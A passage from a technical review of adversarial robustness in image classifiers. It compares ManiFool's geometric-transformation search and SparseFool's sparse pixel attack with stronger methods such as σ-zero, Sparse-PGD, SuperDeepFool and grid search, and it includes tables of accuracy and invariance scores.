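They also measured robustness to random transformations. For each picture, they chose ten random directions on the manifold and moved it a set geodesic distance along each. The random score is the smallest distance at which at least half of the transformed pictures get a different label. This score correlated with the worst-case score, but the two ranked the networks somewhat differently. For example, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks against random transformations, which one would not have predicted from the worst-case scores alone.

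The rankings can differ because the worst-case score depends only on the nearest part of the decision boundary, while the random score depends on how much of the surrounding manifold lies beyond that boundary. If one small, unusual combination of rotation and shear fools a network but almost no other transformation does, the network will have a poor worst-case score and a good random one. The worst-case score matters more when someone chooses the transformation deliberately, and the random score matters more when it arises by chance, such as from a tilted camera.

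### Training on the transformed images

In their last experiment, Kanbak and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on images transformed by ManiFool. For comparison, they trained one copy of the network on the ordinary images and another on randomly transformed images. The random transformations had a geodesic distance that matched the median of ManiFool's. The scores are for affine transformations, after one extra pass through the training images.

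| Extra training | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Ordinary images | 1.10 |
| Random transformations | 1.55 |
| ManiFool transformations | 1.78 |

Training on random transformations gave about two-thirds of the improvement that training on ManiFool's did, without any search. ManiFool's search was also used both to produce the training images and to compute the robustness score, so part of its advantage could come from the network learning to resist this particular search.

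A test with random transformations does not have this weakness. For random transformations with a geodesic distance of 2.5, errors fell by more than 20% after the ManiFool training, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.6%. The network had therefore become more robust in general. But this test compared only the original network with the one trained on ManiFool's images, so it doesn't show that training on ManiFool's images protects against random transformations better than training on randomly transformed images.

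In *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (2019), Paschali, Simson and colleagues adapted the idea to medical images, where training data are scarce. Their method follows ManiFool's search across the decision boundary, then shortens the last step until the image is back on its original side. This produces hard training images that the network used for the search still labels as before. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary images and trained new networks from scratch. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on 1,300 pictures of skin lesions and about 11,600 sections of mammograms, with 30% of each set held back for testing.

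| Test images | No augmentation | Random rotations and flips | ManiFool augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ordinary | 73.8% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Skin lesions, random affine | 65.2% | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| Skin lesions, random projective | 43.7% | 48.2% | 62.6% |
| Mammograms, ordinary | 83.2% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| Mammograms, random affine | 72.3% | 68.5% | 79.7% |
| Mammograms, random projective | 24.8% | 20.8% | 32.5% |

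Across three kinds of network, ManiFool augmentation beat random augmentation by 6 to 15 percentage points on random affine transformations. The gains on ordinary images were smaller, and one network showed no gain on mammograms. The comparison also favors ManiFool, because its images and one of the tests covered the full range of affine transformations, while the random augmentation used only rotations and flips. Kanbak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment was fairer in this respect, and it found a smaller advantage over random transformations.

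### Newer networks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that newer networks are still sensitive to geometric changes. Most of these studies measure accuracy under chosen transformations rather than geodesic distance, so their results can't be compared with ManiFool's scores.

Shifts can reduce the accuracy of convolutional networks like VGG and ResNet, even though these networks apply the same filters everywhere in the picture. The networks also shrink the image as they process it, for example by keeping one value from each 2-by-2 block, and a shift of one pixel changes which values share a block. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues showed this effect on handwritten digits in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026). Accuracy dipped as the digit moved, then recovered each time the shift was a multiple of the block size.

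They also modified VGG-16 to base its final decision on averages over the whole picture instead of values tied to particular positions. On 160 ImageNet classes, this cut the average loss of accuracy under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 9 percentage points to 5. It brought no comparable improvement for rotation, where every version lost accuracy steadily as the angle rose from 0° to 20°.

Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together, are also vulnerable to shifts. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tried every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, 169 in all, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. By this measure, the ImageNet accuracy of XCiT-Small, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. There are few enough shifts to test them all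 without a gradient search, so the result is the true worst case among them.

The accuracy of a redesigned network, which filters out fine detail before shrinking the image, fell only from 81.8% to 81.3% when the images were shifted, but training it took 487 hours instead of 69. In this test, whatever left one side of the picture reappeared on the other. The redesigned network also did best when the shifts imitated a moving camera.

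For rotation, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the ImageNet accuracy of two convolutional networks on the same set of transformed pictures.

| Network | Unchanged | Shifted by cropping | Rotated | Affine | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 72.6% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 78.9% |

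ConvNeXt-B, the newer design, lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 when the pictures were shifted or rotated, but slightly more under affine changes and rescaling. Rotation reduced both models' accuracy the most, but this result depends on how far the pictures were rotated, shifted and rescaled. Geodesic distance would put these changes on a common scale.

*What DINO saw* (2026) found an even sharper contrast between rotation and shift in DINOv2, a vision transformer that turns images into general-purpose features. A simple classifier used these features to label each part of a picture. Its score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456 when the picture was rotated by 90°, but only to 0.760 when it was shifted with wrap-around. However, a 90° rotation is much larger than the changes ManiFool looks for, and sideways pictures are rare in ordinary training data.

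Models that combine vision and language can also have difficulty with rotation. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. With photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 92.7%. With handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10° to 90°, they scored 75.6% and 76.9%, where guessing would give 50%. ManiFool measures a different ability, since a model can label both pictures correctly and still fail to identify one as a rotated copy of the other.

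Changes of viewpoint around solid objects are harder to study because projective transformations can't fully describe them. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. Its accuracy dropped steeply when three-dimensional objects appeared from unusual angles. They attribute such failures partly to the fact that photographers mostly take pictures of objects upright and from familiar sides.

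Their remedy leaves the network unchanged. It generates alternative views of the object, uses other models to select the most typical-looking one, and passes that view to the classifier. This raised accuracy on the difficult views by 50%. For flat rotations, the approach can in principle remove the sensitivity, because every rotated copy produces the same chosen view. But as Singhal and colleagues point out, an invariant answer can still be wrong. If the chosen view is misleading, the classifier will give the same wrong label at every angle.

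## How close do the two methods come to the smallest change?

SparseFool and ManiFool give only upper bounds on the smallest change that fools a network, so a weak search makes the network look more robust than it is. The practical way to find out how far these bounds are above the true minimum is to run a stronger search on the same network. This is easier for ManiFool because a transformation has only a few adjustable numbers, so a search can check nearly all the alternatives on small problems.

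### SparseFool against two earlier attacks

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA, which picks pixels by scoring their influence on the output, and with the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary algorithm and needs no gradient. Despite its name, the one-pixel attack can change any fixed number of pixels. The researchers started it at one pixel and raised the number until the label changed.

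| Network and images | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.66% of pixels, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.3 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.7 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

SparseFool was faster than JSMA and changed fewer pixels every time, but JSMA was at a disadvantage. JSMA needs a target class, which Modas and colleagues chose at random, whereas SparseFool moves toward a nearby class. They counted any change of label as a success for JSMA, but the random target could still direct its search toward a distant part of the decision boundary.

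The one-pixel attack is the more informative comparison. On CIFAR-10 it typically needed one or two pixels, while SparseFool changed 11 to 13, six to seven times as many. The one-pixel attack also took 240 to 300 times as long, so Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. On handwritten digits, SparseFool changed fewer pixels, 13 compared with about 74 for the one-pixel attack. An evolutionary search probably works poorly when it has to find a dozen pixels that fool the classifier together.

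Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 may come from the higher λ that Modas and colleagues used there, which makes SparseFool change more pixels. They acknowledged that SparseFool often doesn't find the sparsest solution, and accepted this in return for speed.

### Attacks that work on the pixel count itself

Newer attacks are faster than the one-pixel attack and better at finding sparse changes. Zhong and Liu tested several on an ordinary ResNet-18 with budgets of 10, 15 and 20 pixels. They included a gradient-free random search, their own Sparse-PGD, and CornerSearch, an older gradient-free method that they could run on only 1,000 images. The table shows accuracy under attack (robust accuracy), so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the network classified 93.9% of the images correctly.

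| Attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 40.6% | 25.3% | 17.5% |
| CornerSearch | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Random search | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse-PGD | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A fooling change of ten pixels or fewer therefore exists for nearly every image, but SparseFool failed to find one for about 43% of the images the network had classified correctly. Even with up to 20 pixels, it failed for about 19%.

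The test does not suit SparseFool, which looks for a small change and cannot use a pixel budget. Zhong and Liu ran it with λ = 3 and cut its result down to the permitted number of pixels. The cutting did not hurt its score, since an 11-pixel change would fail a ten-pixel test anyway. But SparseFool gives one answer and stops, whereas the other attacks can keep trying different sets of ten pixels. A smaller λ might also have brought some of its answers within the budget.

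SparseFool is also at a disadvantage when changes are counted in whole pixels, because it picks single colour values without considering whether they belong to the same pixel. It can reach a limit of 20 pixels after changing only 20 values, while Sparse-PGD can change all three colour values in each pixel it selects, or 60 in total.

These differences affect how good SparseFool looks as an attack, but it still missed a smaller change, so its answers overestimate the minimum number of pixels.

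SparseFool has also lost its advantage in speed. On the sTRADES network, which Zhong and Liu trained on sparse perturbations, SparseFool took 92 minutes for 1,000 images, while the two versions of Sparse-PGD took 42 to 45 minutes.

### σ-zero and a puzzling result

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, made the number of changed values easier to minimize by replacing it with a smooth approximation. If r is the change to one value, on a scale from 0 to 1, it adds

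r² / (r² + 0.001)

to the total. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Unlike the true count, this total falls gradually as a change shrinks, so an attack can follow its gradient.

The approximation alone leaves many tiny changes in the image, so at each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it when it doesn't. After 1,000 steps, it returns the image that fools the network with the fewest changed values. Without the threshold, the median number of changed values rose from 32 to 3,070 on one network and from 20 to 3,068 on another, almost all of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

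Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with SparseFool on ten CIFAR-10 networks, counting single colour values and running every attack with its default settings. The table shows five of these networks. σ-zero succeeded on every image.

| Network | Training | SparseFool's success rate | Median values changed by SparseFool | Median values changed by σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Ordinary | 56.6% | 3,072 | 5 |
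| C1 | ℓ∞ perturbations | 56.4% | 3,072 | 11 |
| C2 | ℓ2 perturbations | 98.7% | 3,070 | 15 |
| C3 | ℓ1 perturbations | 58.3% | 3,072 | 32 |
| C4 | ℓ1 perturbations | 91.1% | 69 | 20 |

SparseFool appears useless on four of these networks, since it often fails and otherwise tends to change every value in the picture. Adversarial training can't explain all four cases, because C5 had none. SparseFool fooled C5 by changing at most 50 values on only 11.2% of the images, and C5 mislabelled about half of those before any attack.

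This is hard to reconcile with the other tests. Modas and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 100% on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, with median changes of 11 and 13 pixels. Zhong and Liu's results broadly agree, as SparseFool fooled their ordinary ResNet-18 on more than half of the correctly classified images within ten pixels. The different ways of counting can't explain the conflict, because changing ten pixels changes at most 30 values. C5 is a different kind of network, a WideResNet-28-10, but it is not especially hard to fool if changing five values is usually enough.

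The medians of exactly 3,072 suggest a problem with the code or its settings. Rounding is one possible cause. The published procedure stops changing values only when the remaining gap is exactly zero, so a gap of even a billionth could make it go on to change all the remaining values by tiny amounts. The ℓ0 count treats each of these as a full change. This explanation is untested and would not account for the images on which SparseFool failed altogether.

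The C5 result is therefore weak evidence about the method. Zhong and Liu's test is better evidence, because they used the official code and a setting that Modas and colleagues had recommended for CIFAR-10. In their test, SparseFool often found a sparse change but regularly missed a sparser one.

σ-zero's results on ImageNet suggest that SparseFool's answers are too large there as well. σ-zero fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 by changing at most 50 values on 95.9% of 1,000 images, although this includes roughly a quarter that the network mislabelled from the start. SparseFool's medians on ImageNet were about 70 to 145 pixels. The networks were different, so the comparison is indirect, but the gap is large.

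σ-zero does not always find the minimum either. When Cinà and colleagues allowed the attacks more steps, a random search fooled C1 within 24 values on 82.9% of the images, compared with 80.9% for σ-zero. Even the small medians in the table are upper bounds.

### Where SparseFool's extra pixels come from

SparseFool can change more values than necessary, partly because it uses ℓ1 in place of ℓ0. In the earlier three-value example it changed only one extra value, but the difference can be much larger.

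Suppose an image has ten nearly white values, each with a slope of 2, that can rise by only 0.05 before reaching the limit, and one black value with a slope of 1 that can rise by 1. The gap to a flat boundary is 1. SparseFool starts with the steepest values. Each of the ten closes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of the gap, so SparseFool changes all ten, for an ℓ1 size of 0.5. Raising the black value to white would close the gap with a single change, but SparseFool doesn't use it because its ℓ1 size would be 1.

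Ranking the values by slope times room, instead of by slope alone, would remove the error in both examples. On a real network, however, this ranking would rely on the flat approximation over even longer distances, where the approximation is least reliable.

SparseFool also stops at the first change that fools the network, without checking whether all of it is necessary. If the first round changes eight values and the second adds five, some of the original eight may no longer be needed, but no step restores them. σ-zero uses a threshold to prune such changes throughout its search. It is an open question how many fewer pixels SparseFool would change if its results were pruned, but a simple test would be to restore each changed value in turn and see whether the label stays wrong.

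A third possible cause is the boundary point that SparseFool takes from DeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who include DeepFool's co-author Moosavi-Dezfooli, showed that this point is often much further away than necessary. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, DeepFool went too far, so its perturbations usually still worked when shortened by almost a tenth. It also went in the wrong direction. A minimal perturbation is parallel to the boundary's normal, so the cosine of the angle between them should be 1. DeepFool's average was 0.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 82°. On the much smaller LeNet, it was 0.89, or about 27°.

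Their method, SuperDeepFool, corrects the direction by projecting the perturbation onto the normal. For example, suppose DeepFool reaches the boundary with the perturbation (5, 0), and the normal there is (3, 4). The projection is

((5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 25) × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4),

which has a length of 3 instead of 5. If the boundary is flat, this shorter perturbation reaches it too. If the boundary is curved, the new point may fall short, so SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the correction until the label changes.

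| Network | DeepFool's median ℓ2 size | SuperDeepFool's median ℓ2 size | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network in the first comparison | 0.15 | 0.10 | 14 and 32 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 and 25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 and 37 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 | 0.80 | 34 and 49 |

On the ordinary ImageNet network, DeepFool overstated the distance to the boundary by a factor of more than three. This contradicts the belief, stated in the original DeepFool paper, that its results came close to the smallest change.

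It is less clear how much this matters for SparseFool, which keeps only DeepFool's end point and the normal there. If the boundary were flat, any point on it would give the same approximation, but on a curved boundary a distant point can give a misleading slope. Even the nearest point in Euclidean distance isn't necessarily the best one, since a sparse change may cross the boundary somewhere else. Running SparseFool with SuperDeepFool in place of DeepFool would show how much of the error comes from this step.

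None of these causes fully explains why SparseFool does so badly on adversarially trained networks. If their boundaries are flatter, as Modas suggested, SparseFool should be more accurate on them. Even if the boundary curves less, it may be too far away for the approximation to hold. Or the gradient may be a poor guide to which pixels to change, as it was on sTRADES. Neither explanation has been tested for ℓ∞-trained networks.

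### ManiFool against a grid search

Kanbak and colleagues checked ManiFool against Manitest, a 2015 method by Fawzi and Frossard that needs no gradient. Manitest lays a grid over the possible transformations and searches outwards from the original image in order of geodesic distance until the classifier's label changes. This guarantees that it finds the smallest fooling transformation on the grid, though a smaller one may lie between the grid points.

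The comparison used 1,000 handwritten digits and a small network with two convolutional layers. It measured both methods' results with the same distance estimate. A higher invariance score here means the search missed smaller transformations that would have fooled the network.

| Permitted changes | Adjustable numbers | ManiFool's score | Manitest's score | Seconds per image (ManiFool, Manitest) |
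|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6, 2.7 |
| Shift and rotation | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6, 23.9 |
| Shift and rescaling | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2, 34.6 |
| Shift, rotation and rescaling | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1, 29.5 |

On these digits, ManiFool's scores were 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's, so it came close to the best transformation on the grid. ManiFool was no faster in practice for shifts alone, but it was more than nine times as fast for transformations with four adjustable numbers.

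The 1% gap in the last row may understate ManiFool's error. A grid with a fixed spacing has far more points in four dimensions than in three, but Manitest took less time with four adjustable numbers than with the three for shift and rescaling. It may have stopped sooner because the label changed at a smaller distance, or the grid may have been coarser. A coarser grid would raise Manitest's score and make ManiFool look more accurate than it was. The scores are also averages, so a gap of a few percent could be consistent with large errors on a few images.

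Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool on larger networks because Manitest was too slow for transformations with many parameters, so they could not check their ImageNet scores in the same way. The ranking of networks would stay the same if every score had a similar error, but it could change if the search worked better on some networks than on others. The scores in the CIFAR-10 training experiment were also unchecked, but the advantage of ManiFool's images over random transformations was about 15%, which is larger than any error in the digit test.

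There is reason to doubt that the digit results carry over. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that gradient-based search could not reliably find the worst rotations and shifts, while grid search did much better. The network's error rises and falls many times as the picture's angle and position change, so a search that only moves toward higher error can get stuck at a low peak.

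ManiFool also follows a gradient, so it could get stuck in the same way, but its line search, momentum and separate runs for different classes give it some protection. It may also need a much shorter search, because it looks for the nearest transformation that changes the label, while Engstrom and colleagues looked for the most damaging one within a fixed range. The 5% gap for shift and rotation on the digits shows that getting stuck was not a serious problem there, but it is weak evidence about a deep network trained on photographs.

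A grid search could show how close ManiFool comes to the smallest fooling combination of rotation and shift, even on ImageNet. Testing 31 angles with each of the 169 shifts that Michaeli and Soudry used would take 5,239 classifications per image and no gradients. If the grid often contained a smaller fooling transformation than the one ManiFool found, ManiFool's ImageNet scores would be too high. The check would be much harder for the affine transformations in Kanbak and colleagues' main comparison, because six adjustable numbers with only ten settings each give a million combinations.
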